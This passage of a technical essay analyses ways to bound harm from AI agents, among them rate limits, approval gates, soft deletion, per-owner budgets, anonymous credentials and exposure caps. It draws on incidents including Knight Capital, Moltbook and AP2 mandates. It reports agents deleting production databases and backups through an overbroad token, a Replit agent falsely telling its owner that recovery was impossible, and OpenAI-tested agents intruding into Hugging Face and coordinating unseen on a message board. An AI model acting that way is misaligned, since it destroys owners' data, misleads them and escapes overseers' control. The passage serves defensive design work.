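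Overcharging is safer but blocks more purchases. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of proposed purchases by value went through. An operator will notice that quickly, but may not notice undercharging until losses appear.

### When one call is too many

Weighting can't help when a single permitted action exceeds the tolerable loss. If M is less than one, no b of at least 1 satisfies the design rule, and the only safe options are to refuse the action or require something else before it can happen.

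In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. By the agent's own account, it had run a function that wiped the database. Even a token bucket that held one credit and refilled at one credit a year would have allowed that single call.

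Lemkin got the data back, but the agent nearly prevented it by telling him recovery was impossible (SFist, 2025). He tried the platform's rollback anyway, and it worked (Vanlightly). The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Someone dealing with an incident should therefore check the service's own recovery tools before believing the agent that caused it.

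In April 2026 a similar deletion also destroyed the backups. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent tried to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took one API call and nine seconds. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and it stored the volume's backups on the same volume.

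The agent had found the access token for that call in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names, but the token also allowed every other operation, including deletion. Crane said the newest backup he could recover was three months old, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. He later confirmed that the data had been recovered. A limiter that covered only the agent's normal tools would not have counted the call, because the call used a different token.

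### Approval, undo periods and soft deletion

One answer is for software to hold a destructive call until a person approves it. The hold has to be outside the model's conversation, or it can disappear as Yue's instruction did. After the incident, her agent wrote a rule into its memory file requiring it to show its plan and get approval before any bulk operation. A rule in that file survives compaction better than a chat message, but the model still has to follow it.

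Approval works only if people read what they approve. Someone who has to confirm 200 deletions one by one will probably stop reading. The software can instead show the full list and ask once, if it then allows only those messages to be deleted.

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to ask only about actions that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tools into five classes, from R0 (calls that leave nothing to undo, such as simple reads) to R4 (which includes showing private information to outsiders). Their software requires approval for tools in R2 and above. Of 536 tools they examined, 62% were in R0 and 6% in R1, so about a third would need approval.

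The share of tools is a poor guide to the number of interruptions, though. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs and found that their system would have interrupted 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule of asking about every call that changes something would have interrupted 1,895 times, so their classes saved no interruptions in this test. The classes are also uncertain. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 ratings with an AI assistant's help, only 75 matched the original list, and most of the others came out higher.

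An undo period lets the agent proceed but delays the permanent effect. Suppose a deletion becomes final only after a time U, and the person who stops the agent also cancels everything still pending. Then only the deletions from the first R − U of the burst are final. If R is no more than U, nothing is lost. Otherwise a token bucket permits at most

b + r × (R − U)

final deletions. With 60 deletions a minute, a capacity of 60 and an undo period of an hour, a response within five minutes saves everything. A response after eight hours leaves up to 25,260 emails gone.

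Soft deletion is the most common form of undo period. The service hides the item but keeps it for a while, as Gmail does with its trash. Yue's agent reported that it had trashed and archived the emails, and if that was accurate, she had 30 days to restore the trashed ones. If a service has no trash, the software around the agent can provide one. *GoEX* (2024) proposed saving a local copy of an email before an agent deletes it.

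This protection fails if the agent can also empty the trash. According to Nylas's guide, permanent deletion requires a wider permission than moving messages to the trash, so an owner can let the agent trash messages without letting it delete them permanently. At PocketOS, by contrast, the call that deleted the data also deleted the backups.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for calling an action exactly reversible. Someone must have saved the complete earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Moving an email to the trash normally meets all three, but sending one doesn't, because deleting the sender's copy doesn't undo what the recipient has read.

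Even an exact restoration can cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes someone else had made after the agent's edit. A rollback at Replit also discards everything done since the checkpoint. The sooner someone notices a bad deletion, the less later work the recovery erases, so a quick response still matters when everything is recoverable.

### Are such limits too tight to be useful?

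An agent that may delete only eight emails a minute needs two hours to clear an inbox that its owner wanted cleared over lunch. An owner who won't wait that long will raise the limit until it no longer protects anything. But the limit is this low because it applies the tolerable loss for permanent deletions to all deletions. If the agent moves mail to the trash, the owner loses some time to a mistake but no emails, so M can be much larger.

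The design rule can therefore apply separately to each kind of action. An owner might choose limits like these:

| Action | Limit | Most in 5 minutes | Most in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, or move to the trash | 100 at once, then 100 a minute | 600 | 48,100 |
| Send an email | 5 at once, then 10 an hour | 5 | 85 |
| Delete permanently | Only with approval | 0 without approval | 0 without approval |

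With these limits the agent can clear 1,000 emails in nine minutes, and its owner has 30 days to correct mistakes. The agent can't use the generous limit for permanent deletions, as long as the limiter distinguishes them from recoverable ones and counts messages instead of requests.

Mohammadi's simulation supports treating refundable and final purchases separately. On a mixture of the two, the budget that priced each type separately let through 1.8 times as much business by value as a cap on the face value of all purchases. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types became more alike. An owner whose agent performs only irreversible actions, such as sending payments, gains little from sorting them by reversibility.

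The budget also had a drawback that sorting doesn't remove. It let through all the ordinary purchases before the price alert but only 14% of those the alert triggered, although some of the triggered purchases may have been sensible. Once the agents had used up the budget, later purchases had to wait for it to refill. Allowing a person to approve up to 50 extra purchases restored 93% of the later activity and added $75,000 of risk, which the company then knew about and had accepted.

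Calling an action reversible also assumes somebody will notice in time. An invoice restored from the trash after three weeks may be overdue, and an archived invitation may be for an event that has already happened. Restoring is easier if the limiter records every message the agent moves, because the trash also contains mail the owner deleted on purpose. Restoring 200 emails one at a time would then use 1,000 of Gmail's quota units, a sixth of the allowance for one minute.

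## Work split across many identities: Moltbook and the Hugging Face intrusion

A mailbox limiter that counts every deleted message still fails if the agents behind it hold several keys. With a token bucket for each, the number of actions that m keys admit in time T is at most

m × (b + rT).

Suppose a service gives every key a bucket of 60 credits that refills at one credit a second, and somebody divides a task among 700 agents. The most they can do depends on how many keys they hold:

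| Keys among the 700 agents | At once | In 1 minute | In 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 42,000 | 84,000 | 252,000 |
| 10 | 600 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| 1 | 60 | 120 | 360 |

The service advertises 60 actions a minute in all three cases. It can't solve the problem by giving each key a 700th of the allowance, because a bucket with a capacity of less than one credit never admits an action.

The formula gives a bound only if something limits m. Suppose registration has its own token bucket, which allows B new keys at once and ρ more per unit of time. A client that starts with m₀ keys holds at most m₀ + B + ρT after time T, so the number of actions is at most

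(m₀ + B + ρT) × (b + rT).

This contains a term in T², so the client's rate keeps rising as long as it registers new keys. But m₀ can matter even more, because if keys never expire, a client can collect them slowly for months and use them all in the same minute. At Let's Encrypt, one IP address can open 10 accounts at once and then 80 more a day. After 30 days it could hold 2,410 accounts with credits for 723,000 orders, although the limit on each domain would still apply. If accounts lapsed after a day, the address could never hold more than 90.

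### Moltbook's limits per agent

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, many of which run on OpenClaw. It opened in late January 2026, and within days the security company Wiz found that anyone could read its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. The site had no rate limiting on registration, so anyone could register millions of agents with "a simple loop".

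Moltbook did nominally limit each agent. Two sites that distribute instruction files for agents, Smithery's *Moltbook* page and MuleRun, list the same three limits: one post per 30 minutes, 50 comments an hour and 100 requests a minute. Neither lists a limit on registering agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study that collected Moltbook's data until the end of March, also reports a limit of about 100 requests a minute. Implexa's copy of the instructions allows only 50 comments a day, so Moltbook may have changed its rules.

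At one post per agent every 30 minutes, the average owner's 88 agents could publish 88 posts at once and more than 4,200 a day. All the registered agents could have published 1.5 million posts at once. Most never posted anything, since the study found only 175,036 different agents in 61 days, in data that covered about 93% of posts and 79% of comments. The ratio of 88 agents per owner therefore shows how easily owners could create identities, but it is weak evidence of how many they used.

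Moltbook doesn't seem to have enforced even the limits per agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, at least 118,199 of them on 5 February. At 50 comments an hour each, four accounts could write at most 4,800 in a day. Li infers that one operator ran all four, because when several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The comments varied a lot in content, though, so several people may have been involved.

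Enforcement would not have helped much. The operator would have needed about 100 accounts instead of four, slightly more than the average owner had.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) also found work that really was spread over many names, with one identical post appearing 2,411 times under 136 agent names. Under a limit of one post per 30 minutes, a single agent would have needed 50 days to publish them, while 136 agents could do it in eight and a half hours. The post was a command to create units of a crypto-asset, so the names may have belonged to many people who each wanted some.

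### The pace of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the solutions to the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of 2.7 a minute. Redwood Research and METR, which both study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the incident together, and Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood puts the number of agents that joined the attack at 700.

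noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reproduces the daily counts. The averages here follow from them:

| Date | Recorded actions | Average per minute | Average per agent that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 | 11.0 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

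These averages would not have triggered a limit of 60 actions a minute, even one that counted all 700 agents together. On the busiest day, the agents used about 9% of that limit. If each agent had its own bucket of 60 credits, the agents could have performed all 17,600 actions at once and still had 24,400 credits left. Over the whole campaign, each agent averaged 25 actions, or about one every four hours.

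Daily averages can hide bursts, and a few hundred actions in one minute would have exceeded a shared limit of 60. The log may also be incomplete, because the timeline covers only the actions that Hugging Face was "able to recover". According to a longer extract in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company retrieved some of the agents' logs. Hugging Face's earlier *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions both "more than 17,000 recorded events" and a swarm of "tens of thousands" of automated actions. But the true average would reach 60 a minute only if the log were missing more than 95% of the actions.

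A limiter at Hugging Face would have counted fewer than 17,600. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July, about two and a half days before it cut them off.

Most of the actions failed or led nowhere, Fortune (2026) reports. If an intruder needs many attempts to find one that works, a limit can delay the successful attempt, though it can't make it less harmful. At one action a minute for the whole group, 17,600 actions would have taken 12 days, which leaves defenders much more time. With the same limit on each of 700 agents instead, they could have taken as little as 25 minutes, though the real time would have been longer because the agents surely had to wait for each other's results.

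Counting refused operations might have shown more. Dubach notes that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys. These fell on at most three dates, so at least one date had 28 or more. An alarm set at 20 such refusals a day across the whole system would have gone off. It would be useful only if legitimate programs rarely cause such refusals, and it would have missed the pattern if it had counted each identity separately.

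### One count per owner or group

The simplest remedy is to count by owner, as DeepSeek does with accounts and OpenAI and Anthropic do with organisations. If Moltbook had done this, its agents together could have published 17,000 posts at once instead of 1.5 million. A single owner limited to 50 comments an hour would have needed 98 days to write the comments posted on 5 February.

To count by owner, a service has to know who the owners are, which reduces their privacy. Moltbook stored its owners' email addresses and social-media names, and the database that Wiz found open exposed them along with the agents' API keys. The count is also less accurate if the service checks owners poorly, because one person can pose as several with a few extra email addresses.

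A budget shared by a group limits its agents' combined use, even if each agent has its own key. HiveMind's pool of model tokens and the purchasing budget in Mohammadi's simulation work this way. The bound is b + rT however many agents there are, but 700 agents that share 60 actions a minute get only one each every 11 minutes and 40 seconds on average. A few busy agents can also use up the whole budget, so a fault in one can stop the rest.

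Setting a shared budget also requires knowing which agents belong together. Whoever starts the agents usually knows this, but groups can form later. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work independently, but about 1,200 of them found one another on a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A budget for each planned team would not have covered this group.

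A budget for the whole test would have counted the intrusion's actions, but they would have used very little of it. If 20,000 agents each need one action a minute for ordinary work, the budget has to allow 20,000 a minute, more than 7,000 times the intrusion's average pace. The operator can instead set a separate, much smaller budget for actions that reach outside systems, and can set it to zero if the test isn't supposed to contact anyone.

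Services that receive requests from an AI company's agents face the same choice. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) says the company usually responds to an attack by blocking all further requests from the source. If the source is an AI platform, this also blocks its honest users. The usual ways of telling visitors apart don't work well here, because a platform's agents share a small range of IP addresses and run the same software.

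Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would let agents prove which platform runs them. Cloudflare doesn't want to extend it to individual users, because websites could then track them. But a single limit for the whole platform is hard to set. *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, an IETF draft from April 2026, argues that when a platform has many subscribers but only a few visit a given site, individual limits are effective and an overall limit is not.

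### Limits on new identities

Services can also make identities harder to obtain. Bluesky, a social network for people, lets one IP address open 100 accounts every five minutes. Each account may create 1,666 records (such as posts and likes) an hour, a limit Bluesky set with its most active human users in mind. The first 100 accounts could therefore create 166,600 records in an hour.

But Bluesky also limits each IP address to 3,000 requests per five minutes, or 36,000 an hour. If each request creates one record and a single counter covers all the accounts, 22 accounts are enough to reach that limit, and more accounts don't raise the total. The total then depends on the number of addresses, so a client with 100 addresses gets 100 times as much through.

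Another method is to set lower limits for new accounts. In Implexa's copy of Moltbook's rules, an established agent may post once every 30 minutes and a new one once every two hours, so a hundred new agents could publish about 1,200 posts a day instead of 4,800. The lower limit also restricts genuine newcomers, and an operator can avoid it by registering agents early and waiting until they count as established.

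Some sites ask each visitor to pass a test. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that Moltbook introduced a verification test for agents in early February 2026. A test adds work for each identity but doesn't limit how many someone can have, since software that passes once can probably pass repeatedly. Tests for human visitors exclude some people they should admit, and Cloudflare says the tests are especially difficult on mobile phones.

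None of these measures covers stolen keys. Anyone who found Moltbook's open database could have acted as any of the 1.5 million agents without registering one, until Moltbook closed the database a few hours after Wiz reported the problem.

### Anonymous credentials with a fixed allowance

Cloudflare's proposal tries to limit each user without telling websites who the user is. It builds on Privacy Pass, an existing protocol in which a user's software collects single-use passes and gives one to a website with each request. For an agent, it would work like this:

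1. The user logs in to the AI platform, which confirms to the issuer of the passes that this user is still within the allowance, for example 100 passes an hour.
2. The agent's software picks a long random number, disguises it mathematically and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number without learning the original. The software removes the disguise and is left with a valid signature on the original number.
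4. The software sends the number and the signature to a website. The website checks that the signature is valid and that nobody has used the number before.

Nobody can forge a pass, because only the issuer can sign one. The issuer signs each pass without seeing its number, so the issuer, the platform and the website can't tell which user received it. One user's 700 agents would share 100 passes an hour, however many IP addresses they used.

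Single-use passes have drawbacks. Issuing 1,000 passes of the most widely used kind takes about 500 kilobytes of traffic. A user can't safely use the same pass on two websites, because the sites could compare numbers and link the visits. A website that detects an attack also can't cancel the attacker's remaining passes.

Cloudflare therefore considers two newer schemes. In the first, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), the issuer grants one credential, from which the software can derive up to N single uses. Each use comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the use comes from a genuine credential without revealing the credential. The software gets N uses at every website that accepts the credential, and it can make them all at the same time. With N = 100 and 50 websites, it can send 5,000 requests at once.

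In the second scheme, Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), the credential contains a balance of credits. The software proves that the balance is sufficient without revealing it, and the website deducts credits for the request and issues a new credential with the remainder. The website can deduct more for suspicious requests, or refuse to issue a new credential, which ends the user's access.

An ACT credential also works as a concurrency cap of one. The software can't start the next request until the new credential has arrived, so a user with 1,000 credits can't spend them all at once. In Cloudflare's measurements, the calculations for each use take about 4 milliseconds, which allows at most 250 requests a second. If each exchange also takes 100 milliseconds of network time, the 1,000 credits last more than a minute and a half. The cap also prevents an honest agent from loading ten pages in parallel.

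Cloudflare suggests combining the two. The user gets an ARC credential that works once at each website and exchanges it there for an ACT credential with a starting balance. Agents could then work on several websites in parallel but make only one request at a time on each, and a website that cut a user off would not affect the user's access elsewhere.

The newer schemes take less server time to issue credentials but more to check them. According to Cloudflare, a server takes 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential for 1,000 uses and 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 passes of the faster single-use kind. Checking each ARC use takes 0.74 milliseconds, compared with 0.057 for a single-use pass. If a user makes all 1,000 requests, the server spends about 741 milliseconds in total on ARC and 156 on single-use passes.

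Access is a more serious problem. Both schemes currently require the issuer and the website to share a secret key, so a credential issued by Cloudflare works only on websites that use Cloudflare. Every scheme also depends on the platform that vouches for its users. If the platform lets one person open 700 accounts, they get 700 allowances, and m is as large as before. Cloudflare expects platforms to be careful because an issuer can stop trusting them. A new platform or someone running an agent at home has no reputation to lose and may find it hard to get credentials at all.

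Anonymity also removes some of the tools people use after an attack. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* says its method can't support blocklists or audits of a bot's past actions, because both require knowing who the client is. Investigators at Hugging Face had to connect thousands of small actions before they could see them as one campaign, and credentials that nobody can link would not have helped them do that.

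## Caps on total exposure: Knight Capital and the US market access rule

A cap on total exposure keeps one running total of the money at risk and blocks any action that would take it above a set amount, however fast the actions come and whoever sends them. Splitting work among many identities doesn't get around this cap, as it can when each identity has its own count. US rules have required stockbrokers to have such caps since 2011. On 1 August 2012 one broker, Knight Capital, had no cap that could stop its orders, and a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes cost it more than $460 million.

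### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders, called parent orders, and split each into smaller child orders that it sent to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete, which capped the running total. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

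In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no setting in each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On 1 August seven servers handled the orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

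Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. The averages in this table follow from the SEC's totals:

| Quantity | Total | Per minute | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed trades | 4 million | 89,000 | 1,480 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 8.8 million | 147,000 |
| Unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | $148 million | $2.5 million |
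| Eventual loss | $460 million | $10.2 million | $170,000 |

Each of the 212 parent orders led to almost 19,000 trades on average.

Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff didn't usually read these messages. When the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly find the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

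### What the market access rule requires

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. Some brokers had let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks, which was called naked access. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010 to end this practice, and brokers had to comply from July 2011, or from November 2011 for some requirements.

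The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would exceed "pre-set credit or capital thresholds in the aggregate". Each customer has a credit threshold, and the broker has a capital threshold for its own trading. The controls must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, judged "on an order-by-order basis or over a short period of time", or because they look like duplicates.

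The SEC explained its reasoning in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. An automatic check with a $1 million threshold would refuse the 167th order, about a sixth of a second after the start.

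The broker must run the check before sending an order, and must count orders sent as well as completed trades. One commenter proposed counting only completed trades, then blocking new orders and canceling open ones once those trades exceeded the limit. The SEC rejected this because a broker's exposure can grow too quickly for that approach.

The broker itself enforces the limit. It must have direct and exclusive control of the financial checks, so it can't rely on customers to check their own orders. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The SEC can punish a broker afterwards, and Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

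### What the SEC found missing

Knight's checks for erroneous orders were mostly at points before SMARS, where there were only 212 ordinary customer orders to check. Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it. It limited how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but that limit didn't cover the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

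Knight also had no firm-wide capital threshold that would automatically block orders. Some trading groups had position limits, but these didn't count open orders. The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. Knight's main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades, fell behind when trading was heavy, and sent no alerts. It also didn't show the limits, so the staff watching it had to remember them. One trading group did have automatic controls that stopped certain strategies when losses reached a limit.

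A rough calculation shows how much an enforced cap could have saved. It assumes that the positions grew at an even pace and that Knight would have lost the same 6.9% of their value at any size:

| Cap on total positions | Time until the cap stops trading | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $6.9 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
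| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The true losses under a cap would probably have been lower, since smaller positions are easier to sell without moving prices. A cap that counted open orders, as the rule requires, would also have stopped trading sooner.

### Why a rate limit would not have been enough

The harm a rate limit permits grows with the response time and the number of keys. An exposure cap of X limits the total at risk to X regardless of the response time or how many programs or servers send orders, as long as they all share one total.

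Knight lost about $115 for each completed trade. A rate limit would have had to hold SMARS to about 190 trades a minute to keep the loss to $1 million over 45 minutes. But SMARS normally handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US stocks, so Knight could hardly have done its usual business at that speed. An exposure cap can allow heavy trading because a broker that passes shares on to its customers holds few of them itself.

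An exposure total falls when the broker sells what it holds, so the cap works like a concurrency cap measured in dollars. The cap doesn't limit what a program loses by trading back and forth. If a program buys a share for $10.01, sells it for $10.00 and repeats this 1,000 times a second, it never holds more than one share but loses $36,000 an hour. Stopping that requires a cap on cumulative losses, which don't shrink when a position closes. A budget for purchases is similar, because the total spent never falls.

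### Reserving the amount first

An exposure cap fails in the same way as Cloudflare's counters if parallel calls can read the total before any of them has updated it. Suppose the cap is $1,000,000, the total stands at $900,000, and two orders for $80,000 arrive at the same moment:

| Event | Check first, add later | Check and add in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Order A | Finds $900,000, passes | Raises the total to $980,000, passes |
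| Order B | Also finds $900,000, passes | Would raise the total to $1,060,000, refused |
| Amount at risk | $1,060,000 | $980,000 |

The bound for calls in flight also applies to orders. With at most F orders in flight, each of at most q dollars, the total can reach X + (F − 1) × q. If the example had a hundred simultaneous orders of $80,000 instead of two, the total would reach $8,900,000.

The cure is to reserve the money before acting:

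1. In a single uninterruptible operation, the limiter adds the most that the action could cost to the total, or refuses the action if the new total would exceed the cap.
2. The program sends the order.
3. When the order is complete, the limiter replaces the reservation with the actual amount.
4. If the exchange confirms that it has cancelled or rejected the order, the limiter releases the reservation.

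The confirmation in step 4 matters because an order can still go through after the program sends a cancel request. Releasing the money as soon as the request is sent would be the same mistake web servers made in the Rapid Reset attacks, when they freed a slot while the work was still running. If no answer arrives, the limiter has to keep the reservation until someone finds out what happened to the order, so lost messages can tie up part of the budget.

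If brokers reserve the full amount of every open order, traders who cancel most of their orders use up their limits mostly on trades that never happen. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount open orders using a reasonable model of how many are likely to be filled. If the model predicts that one in ten will be, a $1 million threshold permits $10 million of open orders. If a sudden price move fills them all, the broker has ten times its intended exposure. The SEC requires brokers to keep checking their models' accuracy, but a model that works on ordinary days may still fail on an unusual one.

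A broker can also avoid a shared counter. In the SEC's example, a customer with a $1,000,000 limit trades on five exchanges, and the broker sets a fixed limit of $200,000 on each. No combination of simultaneous orders can then exceed the total. But the broker may not move the unused part of one exchange's limit to another, so a customer who trades on one exchange can use only a fifth of the total.

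Some firms still get the order of these steps slightly wrong. In *Market Access Controls*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, describes a firm whose system began blocking a customer's orders only after accepting one that exceeded the credit threshold. Other firms had only "soft" blocks, which displayed a warning but didn't stop the order.

### Spending mandates for AI agents

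The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to AI agents that buy things. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its work on secure logins, is now continuing to standardise it. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user who won't be present for a purchase first approves an "open" mandate, a digitally signed record of the conditions the agent must meet. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase and presents both. Descriptions of the first version, such as PayPal's, call the user's advance approval an Intent Mandate.

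AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions a user can set on payments, including the shops allowed, the price range, how often the agent may pay and a total budget. A mandate can serve as a budget for a single task, as in the sample open mandate, which allows a payment of up to $200 to one shop and expires after an hour. A mandate for repeated payments also needs the total budget condition. If an agent may pay up to $100.50 once a month, at most 12 times, with a budget of $1,000, the budget would stop the tenth payment at full price because it would bring the total to $1,005.

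AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's payment details, to check the payment mandate before releasing them. Any card network involved must check the mandate too, and the shop separately checks that the user allowed the items in the basket. All these checks must run in ordinary, predictable code, not in a language model, because, according to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, "all LLMs and Agents MUST be considered potential attackers".

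The protection against parallel purchases is weaker. A verifier checks a budget by adding the new payment to the previous ones and comparing the sum with the maximum. If it approves the payment, it then updates the total. The specification doesn't require the check and the update to happen in one step, so two simultaneous payments could both pass, as the two orders did in the example. Instead, under AP2 the agent's software is supposed to wait for a receipt rejecting the previous attempt before it reuses an open mandate. The parties that process the payment may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. This leaves prevention mainly to the software around the model, and AP2 treats that model as a possible attacker.

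AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests making this safer by having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. If only that code can use the key, the model can't sign a second purchase on its own. The user's protection then depends on how the agent's maker built that code.

The specification also doesn't say who tracks the total when several providers are involved. One of its examples allows payment by card or through UPI, India's instant-payment system. If a different provider handled each method and kept its own total, an agent could spend the budget twice. A user could avoid this by signing a separate mandate, with its own smaller budget, for each method.

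Software that accepts a budget doesn't necessarily enforce it. Farigate, a small vendor whose software checks agents' payments, says in its documentation that it records AP2's budget and recurrence conditions as evidence but still plans to add enforcement. Mismatched units could also cause errors. AP2 states payment amounts in cents but gives no unit for the budget, and its example of 1000.00 looks like dollars. A program that compared a payment directly with that budget would refuse a $199 purchase, because 19,900 is more than 1,000.

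Dakota, a payment service that lets customers set spending limits for agents, reserves money for scheduled payments before they go out. A payment due next month counts towards next month's budget. Because the monthly budget is a fixed window, a limit of $10,000 permits $20,000 within a few minutes around midnight on the last day of the month.

Dakota also had to fix how it changed limits. To change a limit, customers used to cancel the mandate and create another, which Dakota says silently gave the agent a fresh budget. An agent that had spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and then received a new mandate for $20,000 could spend $29,000 that month. Spending now carries over to the amended mandate, so that agent would have $11,000 left.

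HiveMind's token budget for each agent and the model providers' monthly spending caps also limit a running total, but of model use instead of purchases.

### Where a cap on the total falls short

A cap in dollars works for a purchase with a fixed price, but it doesn't limit the harm from an agent that emails a customer list to a stranger, because the email spends nothing. Even in finance, the broker's exposure doesn't measure all of the harm. According to the SEC, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume in 75 stocks whose prices moved by more than 5%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. A cap on Knight's own capital would have reduced these effects only indirectly.

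A cap also limits losses but doesn't prevent them. If a malicious web page tricks a shopping agent into buying worthless goods for $199, a $200 mandate still allows the payment.

A broker might set the threshold too high to help, at a figure it never expects to reach, because refusing a good customer's order is embarrassing and costly. The SEC expects brokers to base each customer's threshold on that customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and to document the decision. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* still lists "unreasonable capital thresholds" among the failings FINRA has found. At Knight, even an enforced cap of $1 billion could have permitted a loss in the tens of millions.

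A threshold that is too low can block legitimate work when it is most urgent. Suppose a broker holds shares worth its full $1 million limit and the price is falling. A control that counts every order as new exposure would refuse a sale that would reduce the broker's risk. It's better to let through orders that reduce the position, but those need reservations too, because two simultaneous orders to sell the whole holding would each look like a reduction but together leave the broker owing as many shares as it had owned.

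Temporarily raising a limit can help a broker handle unusual but legitimate demand. FINRA recommends a documented process for approving these increases and for restoring the original limits afterwards. If the limits weren't restored, each increase would leave the broker with a looser cap.

An agent can have the same problem halfway through a task. With a budget of $1,500 for a trip, it might buy a non-refundable flight for $900 and then be refused a $700 hotel booking. Reserving the estimated cost of the whole trip before buying anything would avoid this, though the estimate might be wrong. In AP2, a shop or credential provider can also return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase directly, which works if the user answers while the room is still available.
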